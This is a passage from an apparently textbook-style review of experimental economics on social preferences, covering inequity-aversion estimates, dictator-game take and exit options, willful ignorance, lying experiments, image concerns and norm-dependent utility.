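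Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) fitted such a model with three types. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, quote one set of their estimates, in which 40.5% of people have an α of −0.16, 47.4% have an α of −0.07 and 12.1% have an α of 0.44. About one person in eight therefore minds being behind a great deal, and the rest are slightly generous to those who have more. The average α, −0.04, would on its own suggest that people are indifferent to being behind.

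Dirichlet process means, a clustering method that Fehr and several colleagues have used, does not require the number of types to be fixed in advance. It starts a new group whenever someone's choices are further than a certain distance, chosen by the researcher, from the centre of every existing group. In one Danish and two Swiss samples, this method found the same three groups, which were altruistic, inequity-averse and predominantly selfish. Spiteful people were too few and too scattered to form a group of their own.

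### The average α and β

For their meta-analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi collected every study they could find that estimated the Fehr-Schmidt parameters. Fehr and Charness (2024) report its latest figures, which cover 297 estimates from 41 articles. The table gives weighted means, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors where available. The last column shows the smallest ultimatum offer that a responder with the mean α would accept.

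| Tasks | Mean α | Mean β | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.533 (0.32 to 0.75) | 0.326 (0.26 to 0.40) | 26% |
| **Dictator choices** | 0.266 (0.08 to 0.45) | 0.387 (0.31 to 0.46) | 17% |
| **Strategic games** | 0.727 | 0.214 | 30% |

On average, then, people dislike both being behind and being ahead. The average β is below the 0.4 needed to cooperate with a cooperator in the running dilemma, but many people in a population with this average could still have a β above 0.4.

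The gap between tasks is a problem for the model, which treats α and β as traits of a person that should not depend on whether the other player can act. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that estimates of α from strategic games also pick up reciprocity. This fits the earlier finding that responders reject a low offer more often when the proposer had a fairer alternative. Nunnari and Pozzi also suggest that β is higher in dictator choices because a dictator is solely responsible for the result. Another possible reason is that players in strategic games see each other as opponents. Whatever the reason, a researcher who wants to predict rejections should not use an α estimated from dictator choices.

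The estimates also vary widely around these averages. In the 2022 version of the data, which has 289 estimates from 40 articles, 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that α is never smaller than β, but α exceeded β in only about 40% of the 140 pairs of estimates. The correlation between the two parameters was 0.04, so groups with a high α showed no sign of also having a high β. Sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variation in α, and the rest reflected real differences within and between studies.

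Selective publication could have inflated the mean α, because imprecise studies tended to report higher values. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias. When they corrected for it anyway, the mean α in that version fell from 0.47 to 0.34 and the mean β rose from 0.33 to 0.40. Both remained clearly above zero.

### Students and everyone else

Of the 42 studies in that version, 31 used only college students. Students are cheap to recruit and understand instructions quickly, but the preferences these experiments measure are unusual in students. Fehr and Charness collected results from the equality equivalence test in several populations. The first row below pools their five student samples, from Austria, Poland and Germany.

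| Sample | Altruistic | Inequity-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students (800)** | 37% | 9% | 5% | 48% |
| **Denmark (885)** | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| **United States (1,000)** | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| **Germany, 2016 (2,794)** | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |
| **Germany, 2018 (2,583)** | 12% | 68% | 11% | 8% |

Almost half of the students were selfish, compared with at most a fifth of any broad sample. Inequity aversion was two to seven times as common in the broad samples as among students. The clustering studies, which also used broad samples, classified 37% of people in Denmark as inequity-averse and 33% as predominantly selfish. In Switzerland, one estimate was 51% inequity-averse and 15% predominantly selfish, and the other was 46% and 24%. The two Danish studies found noticeably different shares, so the exact figures depend on the method.

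Other experiments show the same contrast. In a representative American sample, dictators gave away 39% of the money on average, while Caltech undergraduates gave 14%. In Norway, men gave 40% and women 42%, while male students gave 23% and female students 32%. These differences matter for the dispute about equality and total payoff because much of the evidence against inequity aversion came from students, and a theory that fits students well may still miss the most common preference in the population.

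With the 50-budget method, 40% of Berkeley students and 32% of Yale law students put almost no weight on the other person's payoff, compared with 16% of Americans under 40, so age alone does not explain the gap between students and other Americans. Social background does not seem to explain it either, since Americans with high incomes and a good education chose much like other Americans. In related studies, 28% of medical students were close to selfish, compared with 15% of practising doctors. People may become less selfish after they leave university, but studies that compare different people cannot show that.

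Nunnari and Pozzi, by contrast, found no significant difference between students and other participants. They estimated the difference in α at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which is too imprecise to rule out a large gap. Only four of their 42 studies used a nationally representative sample, and the averages they compared came from studies that used different tasks. The equality equivalence test gives the better comparison because it used similar questions in every population.

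Every question in the test includes an equal option, so a bored participant who always ticks it will look inequity-averse. Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec (2021) replaced equality with another reference point and found similar results, but their participants were 101 Polish students, few of whom were inequity-averse.

### The same person in different games

If α and β describe a person, measuring them in one game should help predict what she does in another. Blanco and colleagues tested this by having their participants also play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public-goods game. In the dilemma, each player earned 14 pounds if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 17 and the cooperator 7. A second mover should return cooperation if β is at least (17 − 14)/(17 − 7) = 0.3. In the public-goods game, the marginal return was 0.7,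 so contributing nothing is dominant for anyone with a β below 0.3. The model therefore predicts that the same people will be willing to cooperate in both games, provided they expect the other player to contribute in the public-goods game.

The distribution of α and β predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but an individual's parameters were poor predictors of her choices in the other games. Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a model predicts that people with a β above 0.3 will return cooperation, and that 60% of people have such a β and 60% return cooperation. The model predicts the group's rate exactly, but if the two traits are unrelated, it is right about only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals, barely better than chance. When Blanco and colleagues pooled everyone in a logit model, α, β and the error parameter were all significantly different from zero, so a model can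 fit aggregate data well and still predict individuals poorly.

Jonathan Chapman and colleagues (2023) found a similar lack of connection across a much broader set of 21 behavioural measures, according to *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Six underlying components captured much of the variation, and altruism, willingness to punish and inequity aversion were nearly unrelated. This fits poorly with the Fehr-Schmidt model, in which a high α makes people punish free riders.

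Preferences are more stable when researchers repeat the same task. Bruhin and colleagues measured 196 students twice, three months apart, and found correlations of 0.48 and 0.56 for the two inequality parameters. A person's type also helped to predict behaviour in other games, a more encouraging result than that of Blanco and colleagues. In a Swiss sample of 415 people, the correlations over three years were 0.46 and 0.43. Measurement error lowers such correlations, so the underlying preferences are probably more stable than these figures suggest.

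The stability of types is harder to judge, because some people would be assigned the same type twice by chance. In the Swiss sample, 68% were assigned the same type both times, compared with about 37% expected by chance given the type shares. In the German sample, 60% kept their type over two years, compared with about 47% expected by chance. The German chance figure is higher because two thirds of the participants were inequity-averse in each year. The Swiss participants answered more questions, which may be why their classification was more reliable.

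### Preferences or mistakes

Some apparent generosity may come from people who do not understand the game. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995), James Andreoni compared an ordinary public-goods game with one that paid players according to their rank in earnings, which removed any reason to cooperate out of kindness. He concluded that about three quarters of participants cooperated and about half of these were confused about the incentives. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) had people play with computers, which could not benefit from their contributions, and also attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion.

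Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) extended this objection to conditional cooperation. Many of their participants contributed more when a computer contributed more, even though they knew no person would gain from it. Reciprocity and inequity aversion towards other people do not explain this behaviour. Some participants may have misunderstood the payoffs, and others may have matched their partners out of habit. In either case, researchers will overestimate social preferences if they infer them from contribution schedules alone.

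Because of cognitive noise, a person who understands the rules may still perceive the amounts imprecisely, and so respond too little when they change. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Niklas Witzig (2024) made choices harder by replacing plain amounts with sums that participants had to work out. Participants became less sensitive to the amounts and favoured the other person more often. A similar effect appeared when they only compared numbers, with no one else's money at stake.

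In the standard dictator game, a selfish player can err only by giving too much, because she cannot give less than nothing. In the equality equivalence test, she can err towards either generosity or spite, so random errors should produce both. Such errors cannot explain why inequity-averse Germans outnumber spiteful ones by about five to one, but a habit of ticking the equal option might.

The argument that people give because they are confused is weaker for dictator games than for public-goods games. A dictator can see that keeping everything pays most without predicting anyone's behaviour or calculating a return. Valerio Capraro and others routinely exclude online participants who cannot say which choice earns them the most, and many of the remaining dictators still give. Andreoni and Miller's dictators also made mostly consistent choices as the price of giving changed, which people choosing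 at random rarely do. Confusion probably inflates estimates from public-goods games substantially, but it does not explain giving in general.

### Comparing theories by prediction

Most studies estimate one utility function or compare a handful, but Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 476 in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. In their main experiment, 73 students took turns choosing between two divisions of points and predicting one another's choices. The payoffs varied randomly between 1 and 5. To avoid favoring needlessly complex functions, the researchers compared them using criteria that improve with fit but worsen with each added parameter.

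The winning function has seven parameters and makes large payoffs count more than proportionally. It separates altruism, a direct concern for the other person's payoff, from envy and guilt about payoff gaps. The Fehr-Schmidt model cannot separate these concerns because each of its parameters represents both. On average, participants weighted their own payoff about three times as heavily as the other person's. About 27% put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. A wish to be ahead was largely unrelated to a wish to harm.

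There are reasons to be cautious about these estimates. The students received no pay, so they gave up only points by being generous. About 16% appeared to dislike earning points for themselves, which looks more like inattention or play than a preference. Students could also meet the same partners again, so some of their kindness may have been meant to build a reputation.

Jackson and colleagues used a language model in place of a utility function. They gave it a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", asked it to play a game, and searched for the profiles that led it to choose most like real people. Their data contain 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from classic games. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the distribution of behaviour closely.

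People may still care about altruism and fairness even though neither is on that list. The language model may already play generously without being told to, and a trait such as trust can produce much of the same behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not reveal people's motives.

They also fitted a single profile to each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. The best profiles fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. A profile chosen from a person's other games predicted their behaviour in a left-out game well for almost everyone, judged against machine-learning models trained on that game. This suggests that people are more consistent across games than Blanco and colleagues found, but that this consistency involves attitudes to risk and strategic skill as well as concern for others' payoffs.

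## Choices that payoffs alone cannot explain

Every estimate of α and β assumes that people's choices depend only on who gets how much. Some responders violated this assumption by rejecting an 8–2 offer more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5. Reciprocity can explain their choices, because they were reacting to what the proposer had done. In a dictator game, however, the recipient does nothing, so the dictator has no kindness or unkindness to repay. If dictators still choose differently when the payoffs are the same, something other than payoffs and reciprocity must be affecting their choices.

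### The test

If utility depends only on payoffs, a player always ranks any two divisions of money in the same order. Suppose she picks division x when y is also available, and the experimenter then adds a third division, z. She may switch to z if she prefers it, but she has no reason to switch to y, because U(x) ≥ U(y) still holds. So in a large group, adding an option should never increase the share of people who choose an existing one. This also holds if players make random logit errors, because an extra option lowers the probability of choosing each of the others.

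If people care only about payoffs, they should choose the same divisions under any two procedures that offer the same set of divisions.

### Giving when taking is possible

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, ran the first test with students at the University of Maryland. Dictators and recipients each received 5 dollars, and dictators received another 5. In the baseline, a dictator could give away any part of the extra 5 dollars, in steps of 50 cents. In a second version, the dictator could also take 1 dollar from the recipient, and in a third, up to 5. Each student took part in only one version.

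| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Median gift | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give only** | 24 | 71% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| **Give, or take 1 dollar** | 46 | 35% | 0 | 0.33 |
| **Give, or take up to 5 dollars** | 50 | 10% | −4.50 | −2.48 |

Capraro and colleagues report that when dictators could only give, in the baseline, gifts peaked at 2.50 dollars, which leaves both players with 7.50. When dictators could also take a dollar, that peak disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing. Only 20% took the dollar, and about 45% neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the baseline.

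A dictator who gives 2.50 in the baseline prefers payoffs of 7.50 each to 10 for herself and 5 for the recipient. The new option, which pays her 11 and the recipient 4, was chosen by 20% of dictators. Even if all of them would have been among the 71% who gave something in the baseline, 51% should still have given. Only 35% did. The remaining 16% seem to have preferred giving in the baseline but keeping when the new option was available, although the payoffs from both were unchanged.

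The rise from 29% to 45% in the share of dictators giving nothing could be due to chance, because the baseline had only 24 dictators. The fall in the share who gave, from 71% to 35%, is statistically significant and enough to reject the standard models. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a dictator gives only if her β is at least one half, and taking would then make her no better off. The Bolton-Ockenfels and Andreoni-Miller functions also imply that a giver won't become a taker, so the share of givers should have stayed at 71%. An outcome-based preference could fit List's numbers only if many dictators most liked having 11 and leaving the recipient 4, then 7.50 each, and least liked having 10 and leaving 5, which is possible but odd.

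The finding that dictators give less when they can also take is well established. Nicholas Bardsley observed this before List did, in an experiment published in 2008 that let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect of a take option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2013) re-coded those experiments in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found that the option substantially reduced giving.

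One explanation is that dictators are unsure whose money it is and treat permission to take as a sign that it is theirs. *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this online with Danish adults aged 21 to 84. Adding an option to take reduced the share of givers from 74% to 34%. In another pair of games, both players first earned the same amount for the same work, which should have settled who was entitled to what. The share of givers still fell, from 71% to 36%. The effect was similar across sex, age and education level.

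List suggests that the available options indicate which norm applies. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the most selfish choice available, but restrained when the dictator could have taken money. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reports that people rate keeping everything as less inappropriate when taking is possible.

### Taking instead of giving

In a taking game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much of it to take. Taking 60% has the same result as giving 40%. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money in taking games and 27.5% in giving games. This difference of 0.26 standard deviations is small enough that many single experiments did not detect it. The difference was larger when participants had earned the money and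 when the recipient was a charity.

This is compatible with List's finding that a take option made dictators less generous. List added a more selfish option, which made keeping everything look better by comparison. A taking game has the same final divisions as an ordinary dictator game, but every selfish choice becomes an act of taking.

People may dislike taking, or they may dislike losing money they already have, which would make giving more painful than taking less. Flage describes an experiment that helps to separate these explanations, in which Korenok and colleagues let dictators choose between a giving game and a taking game with identical possible payoffs. Someone who mainly dislikes losses should prefer the taking game, where she starts with nothing to lose. A large majority chose the giving game, and dictators were willing to give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

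### Paying to leave the game

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked students at Carnegie Mellon University, the dictators, to divide 10 dollars with another student. After the dictators had decided, but before the recipients knew anything about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator 9 dollars to leave. If a dictator accepted, the recipient got nothing and never learned there had been money to share.

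In the Fehr-Schmidt model, no dictator with 10 dollars to divide would choose to leave the game with 9 dollars and give the recipient nothing. Leaving is worth 9 − 9β, where β measures how much the dictator dislikes being ahead. Staying and keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β, which is more for every β below 1. A dictator who wants the recipient to have something can stay, keep the same 9 dollars and give 1. Yet 20 of 61 dictators left, including 17 of the 43 who had decided to give something.

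The dictators who took the exit may have wanted to escape a difficult decision, or may have thought that the experimenters would not have offered an exit unless they wanted people to use it. To check, Dana and colleagues ran a private version in which recipients never learned about the game, whatever the dictator did. Any gift arrived with a note describing it as an additional payment for taking part in the session. The payoffs and the exit offer were the same, but only 1 of 24 dictators left, compared with 9 of 21 in the ordinary game run alongside it. No utility function that depends only on payoffs can explain this difference.

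Dana and colleagues propose that dictators care about what the recipient expects. If a dictator has 10 dollars, gives m and thinks the recipient expects q, her utility is

U = 10 − m − a|q − m|,

where a is her sensitivity to the recipient's expectations. Suppose q is 5. If a is above 1, she gives 5 and has a utility of 5. If a is below 1, she gives nothing and has a utility of 10 − 5a. Leaving the game reduces the expectation to zero and gives her a utility of 9, so she leaves whenever a is above 0.2. The function therefore explains why both generous and selfish dictators might pay to leave.

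Concern for appearances alone, though, predicts too much leaving and too little private giving. Everyone who gives 5 because the recipient expects it should take the exit, yet most givers stayed. In the private game q is zero and nobody should give anything, but 13 of the 24 dictators did. The average gift across all 24 was 1.79 dollars, compared with 2.67 in the ordinary game, a difference that could be due to chance. Concern for appearances explains why some people leave the game, but it probably doesn't explain most giving.

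*Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006) reports that 74% of participants shared when they had to play a dictator game, and that sharing fell significantly when they could avoid it. Avoiding the game paid as much as playing and keeping everything, so anyone who preferred sharing to keeping everything should have played. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people extra to enter. The total amount shared rose, but those who entered gave less on average, because the subsidy mostly attracted people who shared little.

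### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a moral demand by not finding out about it. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, the chooser received 6 dollars from option A and 5 from option B. One option paid the recipient 5 dollars and the other paid 1, but the chooser did not know which was which. She could find out for free by clicking a button.

Suppose the options conflict with probability c, meaning that A pays 6 and 1 while B pays 5 each. A chooser who cares only about payoffs and would otherwise pick A gains

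c × [max(U(6, 1), U(5, 5)) − U(6, 1)]

from clicking. This is never negative, and it is positive for anyone who prefers 5 each. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, that includes everyone with a β above 0.2. A selfish chooser has no reason to click, but a fair-minded one does.

Of the participants who could choose whether to see the payoffs, 44% decided without looking. Participants who saw the payoffs from the start chose the fair option much more often, so some people must be fair when they know the consequences and yet decline to learn them. This contradicts outcome-based preferences. The 44% figure alone would not, because everyone who didn't look could have been selfish.

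*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collects ignorance rates from 14 studies of this game. Of 3,332 participants, 45% stayed ignorant, and rates in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. Some participants paid to remain ignorant.

But people also stay ignorant for reasons other than having an excuse. Grossman and Hua note that inattention and limited memory may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see the payoffs, and fewer still when the computer revealed them by default. But laziness cannot explain all of it, because many people click to learn the recipient's payoff only after they have decided. A few people even avoid information about payoffs so that they will not be tempted away from a generous choice.

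### Telling the truth at a cost

In 2005 Uri Gneezy published a sender-receiver game with two possible divisions of money, A and B. Only the sender knew the payoffs. He told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn her more, and she then chose one. Gneezy compared senders with dictators who chose directly between the same divisions. The table shows how many dictators chose the division that was better for themselves and how many senders lied to try to get it.

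| Gain to the chooser | Loss to the other | Dictators who chose it | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 dollar** | 1 dollar | 66% | 36% |
| **1 dollar** | 10 dollars | 42% | 17% |
| **10 dollars** | 10 dollars | 90% | 52% |

Payoffs matter, since people lied less often when the lie did more harm and more often when it earned them more. Still, in every row many people would take the money directly but would not lie to get it. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik pointed out in 2009 that the figures are consistent with a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. The ratio of liars to selfish dictators is 55%, 40% and 58% in the three rows.

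A sender might also tell the truth because he expects the receiver not to believe him. Capraro and colleagues report that many people still tell the truth in versions of the game where the receiver makes no choice, so a double bluff cannot explain their honesty there.

Some lies would earn both players the same extra amount, x dollars. Such a lie leaves the payoff gap unchanged, so an inequity-averse player gains x from it. A player with linear preferences also gains x, because (1 − w)x + wx = x for any weight w on the other player's payoff, whether positive (altruism) or negative (spite). All the standard outcome-based models therefore predict that everyone will lie. Capraro and Perc report that in several experiments a significant proportion of people told the truth anyway.

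Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi removed the receiver in an experiment published in 2013. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Nobody could catch a liar, so a selfish player would always report a five. Someone who wanted to save the experimenters money might report less, but would have no reason to base the report on the roll.

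Nobody can identify individual liars, but the distribution of reports shows roughly how many there are. Only an honest person would report a six, and one sixth of honest people should roll one, so multiplying the share of sixes by six gives the share of honest participants, which was about 39%. Around a fifth lied as much as possible, while others lied only partly, for instance by claiming a four. A partial lie earns less than a full one but looks less suspicious, so these participants seem to have cared about appearing honest. After combining 90 studies of this kind and running new experiments, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond concluded in 2019 that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

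### Looking fair to others and to oneself

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim turned the wish to look fair into a utility function in 2009. A dictator who keeps a share x of the money has utility

U = F(x, m) + tG(x − ½).

Here m is her social image, which depends on how fair other people think she is, and t is how much she really cares about fairness. F increases with both money and image. G is highest at an equal split and falls faster and faster as x moves away from it. Other people cannot observe t, so they infer it from what she does.

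If image doesn't matter, F is x and G is −(x − ½)², then the dictator keeps ½ + 1/(2t). With t = 10 she keeps 55%, and no finite t makes her give exactly half. The Bolton-Ockenfels model has the same difficulty. Image solves it, because keeping 55% would make her look less fair than people who keep 50%, and the damage to her image can outweigh the extra money. People who care a lot about fairness therefore give exactly half, and few people give slightly less.

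To test whether dictators care about their image, Andreoni and Bernheim sometimes let chance override the dictator and give the recipient a fixed amount, either nothing or 1 dollar out of 20. The recipient saw only the result. A dictator who cares only about payoffs should ignore this possibility, since her choice matters only when chance does not intervene. If she cares about her image, she can hide a selfish choice by giving exactly the fixed amount. As the probability of an override rose, fewer dictators gave half and more gave exactly the fixed amount, even when it was 1 dollar and they could have given nothing.

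The same motive can explain several of the other results. A take option makes giving nothing look less selfish, leaving the game prevents the recipient from forming an opinion, and ignorance makes a selfish choice harder to interpret. Dana and colleagues suggest that people automatically care what others think of them, even a stranger who will never learn their name. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that most people would not pick their noses in view of strangers on a passing train.

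People may also want to think well of themselves. The exit experiments offer little support for this explanation, because leaving should protect a dictator's self-image just as well in the private game, where almost nobody left. Experiments on deliberate ignorance offer more support. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information even in double-blind experiments, where experimenters cannot link choices to names and the only remaining audiences are an anonymous recipient and the chooser herself.

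### Guessing what the experimenter wants

In a dictator game, someone in authority gives a student money and asks whether she would like to share it with a stranger, which may sound like a request to share. An option to take money may likewise lead her to think that the experiment is about taking. Bardsley favoured this interpretation and argued that giving in dictator games may be an artefact of the experiment. List suspected that almost everyone would take the full 5 dollars with complete anonymity and suitable instructions.

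Anonymity does not fully answer the objection, because people can follow a hint even when nobody knows who they are. The experiment by Cappelen and colleagues was online and double-blind, yet its instructions told dictators that they could take money. A better approach is to measure how strongly people respond to hints. In 2018, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth told participants in 11 standard tasks what the researchers expected. They estimated that such expectations typically shift behaviour by no more than about 0.13 standard deviations. In the Danish experiment, the take option reduced the share of givers by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is too much for a typical hint to explain. The 8-point gap between giving and taking games is closer to what hints could produce.

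The private exit game is stronger evidence because both groups received the same hint. It directly refutes the claim that choices depend only on payoffs, although the comparison involves just 45 dictators. Some people refuse to tell lies that would benefit both parties, which contradicts every standard outcome-based model, and Gneezy's comparison shows that fewer people choose the same divisions when they have to lie to get them. The take-option results rule out the usual utility functions, but not every possible function of payoffs. Information avoidance is harder to interpret because some of it is inattention.

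Payoffs still matter. A third of Danish dictators gave money even when they could have taken it, and more than half of the dictators in the private game gave to someone who would never know the dictator had a choice. Outcome-based models remain useful for predicting how people respond to different payoffs when the available actions and the audience stay the same.

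## Utility that counts social and personal norms

If dictators give less when they could also take because a different norm then applies, a utility function should include the norm. Norm-dependent utility adds to the value of money a term for how appropriate an action is. In its simplest form,

Uᵢ(a) = πᵢ(a) + φᵢN(a),

where N(a) rates action a from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate), and φᵢ is the weight that player i puts on the rating. The ratings are the same for everyone in a group, but the weights differ. A player with φ = 0 maximises money. A player with φ = 2 would give up as much as 4 dollars to do something rated +1 instead of something rated −1.

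In the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose cooperating has a rating of +1 and defecting a rating of −1. The row player's utilities are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + φ | φ |
| **Defect** | 5 − φ | 1 − φ |

Cooperating is a best response to cooperation if φ ≥ 1 and to defection if φ ≥ ½. A player with a weight between ½ and 1 cooperates only with defectors, because cooperating costs her 1 dollar against a defector and 2 dollars against a cooperator. Linear altruism has the same odd implication. A player who expects cooperation with probability p cooperates when φ ≥ (1 + p)/2, so trusting the other player makes her less likely to cooperate, which is the opposite of what real players do.

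The model does better if the rating depends on what the other player does. Suppose the ratings stay at +1 and −1 against a cooperator, but both actions are rated 0 against a defector. The player then always defects against a defector, and cooperates with a cooperator if φ ≥ 1. If she expects the other player to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates when p ≥ 1/(2φ − 1), which is one third for φ = 2. The content of the norm therefore matters as much as the weight people put on it, so a researcher needs a way to find out what the norm is.

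### Paying people to guess each other's ratings

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure injunctive norms separately from behaviour. Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people at three American universities to rate actions in dictator games they did not play themselves. Each rater read a description of a game, including the dictator's possible actions and their payoffs, and rated each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The scale had no neutral category, because raters might have chosen it merely as an obvious way to match one another's ratings.

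At the end, the experimenters drew one game and one action at random. A rater earned an extra 5 or 10 dollars, depending on the site, if her rating of that action matched the most common rating in her session. She therefore had a reason to report what she thought others would say, even if she disagreed with it. The method relies on the assumption that strangers coordinate most easily on a shared norm. Krupka and Weber converted the four ratings into scores of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and used the average score as N(a).

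Their main comparison involved two games with identical final divisions. In the standard game, the dictator starts with 10 dollars and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" game, each starts with 5 dollars, and the dictator can give or take up to 5. These were the average ratings of some of the actions:

| Dictator's and recipient's final payoffs | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| **10, 0** | −0.80 | −0.90 |
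| **8, 2** | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| **6, 4** | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| **5, 5** | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| **0, 10** | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters judged an equal split the most appropriate action in both games, and ending up with slightly more than half less appropriate if it required taking. They mostly agreed about selfish actions but much less about extreme generosity. In the standard game, giving away everything had an average rating of 0.18, but 43% of raters called it very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate.

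### From ratings to choices

A dictator who keeps everything in the standard game has a utility of 10 − 0.80φ, and one who splits equally has 5 + 0.87φ. Splitting is better if φ exceeds 5/1.67, or about 3.0. In the bully game the threshold is 5/1.83, or about 2.7, so more dictators should split equally. Krupka and Weber also predicted that those who did not split equally would be more likely to keep everything in the bully game, since taking a little is almost as bad as taking a lot.

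They tested this with 106 other students, who each played one of the two games for real money. Excluding the few dictators who gave away more than half, 17% chose the equal split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who left the recipient less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Both differences were statistically significant once Krupka and Weber controlled for class size.

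They then used a logit model to estimate the weights from the choices. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one was worth $5.66 to the average dictator, which implies a φ of 2.83. A dictator with this weight who always maximized utility would split equally in the bully game and keep everything in the standard game.

The same raters also judged earlier experiments in which dictators could leave the game or take money:

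| Action | Rating |
|---|---|
| **Play, and keep all 10 dollars** | −0.82 |
| **Leave the game with 10 dollars** | −0.07 |
| **Give nothing when only giving is possible** | −0.75 |
| **Give nothing when taking 1 dollar is possible** | −0.26 |

If leaving pays 10 dollars and has a rating of −0.07, a dictator needs a φ of about 5.3 to prefer playing and splitting equally. Dictators with a φ between 3.0 and 5.3 would share if they had to play and leave if they could. This fits Lazear and colleagues' finding that sharing falls when people can avoid the game. The estimated value of acting very appropriately instead of very inappropriately was 5.68 dollars in that experiment, almost the same as before. It was only 2.67 dollars in List's experiment, where dictators divided 5 dollars instead of 10.

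A stricter test uses the weights from one experiment to predict behaviour in another. With the weights from their own games, Krupka and Weber correctly predicted how behaviour would change when dictators could leave or take, and that many would choose not to learn the recipient's payoff. But the same weights predicted more fairness than was observed in games with 5 dollars at stake. With these ratings, the utility function also shares a weakness of the linear Fehr-Schmidt model. Both predict that a dictator who never errs gives either half or nothing, but 46% of dictators in the standard game gave between 1 and 4 dollars.

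### Waiting at a red light

The weight φ in these estimates is an average. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured each person's willingness to follow a rule in a task that affected nobody else. A stick figure walks across a computer screen and stops at five red traffic lights. Each light turns green after 5 seconds, but the participant can press a button to walk on sooner. She starts with 8 euros and loses 8 cents per second, so waiting at every light costs her 2 euros. The instructions include the rule to wait for green, but no reason for it and no mention of a penalty.

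Under any outcome-based preferences, she would walk on immediately, because only her own money is at stake. But 62.5% of participants waited the full 25 seconds, compared with 12.5% in a control condition that described the lights without stating a rule. Stating the rule therefore had a large effect beyond any habit of stopping at red lights.

In one treatment, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then secretly sorted 72 participants into groups of four by how long they had waited at the lights, and each group played ten rounds of a public-goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. Groups of rule-followers and groups of rule-breakers both began by contributing 58% of their endowment on average, but by the last round the rule-followers contributed 64% and the rule-breakers 29%. The difference probably understates the effect of rule-following, because many people in the "rule-breaking" groups had waited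 at every light.

When the groups were unsorted, individuals who had waited longer did not contribute more, which suggests that they were not simply more generous. Contributions in all these groups fell from about 60% to just over 40%. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov infer that the norm is conditional cooperation. On their interpretation, rule-followers can sustain cooperation with each other, but stop contributing when they are grouped with people who don't follow the norm. More direct evidence for this is weak. Those who waited longer responded more to others' contributions, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.078).

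Rule-following also predicted some choices in two-player games. In a trust game, the first mover sends money, the experimenters triple it, and the second mover decides how much to return. Groups of rule-followers returned more but did not send more. In ultimatum games, rule-following responders demanded higher offers, but rule-following proposers did not offer more. The lack of a difference in sending and offering makes sense if those choices depend partly on what a player expects the other to do. Among 67 dictators, the correlation between waiting time and giving was 0.19 (p = 0.061). The most obedient tenth gave nearly twice as much as the least obedient tenth, but each tenth had only seven people.

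A sceptic could say that the task measures obedience to experimenters, and that the same people share money because they think the experimenters want them to. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this but argue that wanting to do what an experimenter expects is itself a form of norm-following. Their argument is a reasonable account of behaviour in laboratories, but it gives less reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

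People can also wait at the light for several reasons. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, distinguish intrinsic respect for rules from incentives, social expectations and concern for others. They studied these four influences in online experiments with 14,034 participants, using a simpler version of the task with a single light. A participant who waits because she believes others expect it may behave differently elsewhere from one who respects any rule, even if both wait equally long at the light.

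### Norms that depend on other people

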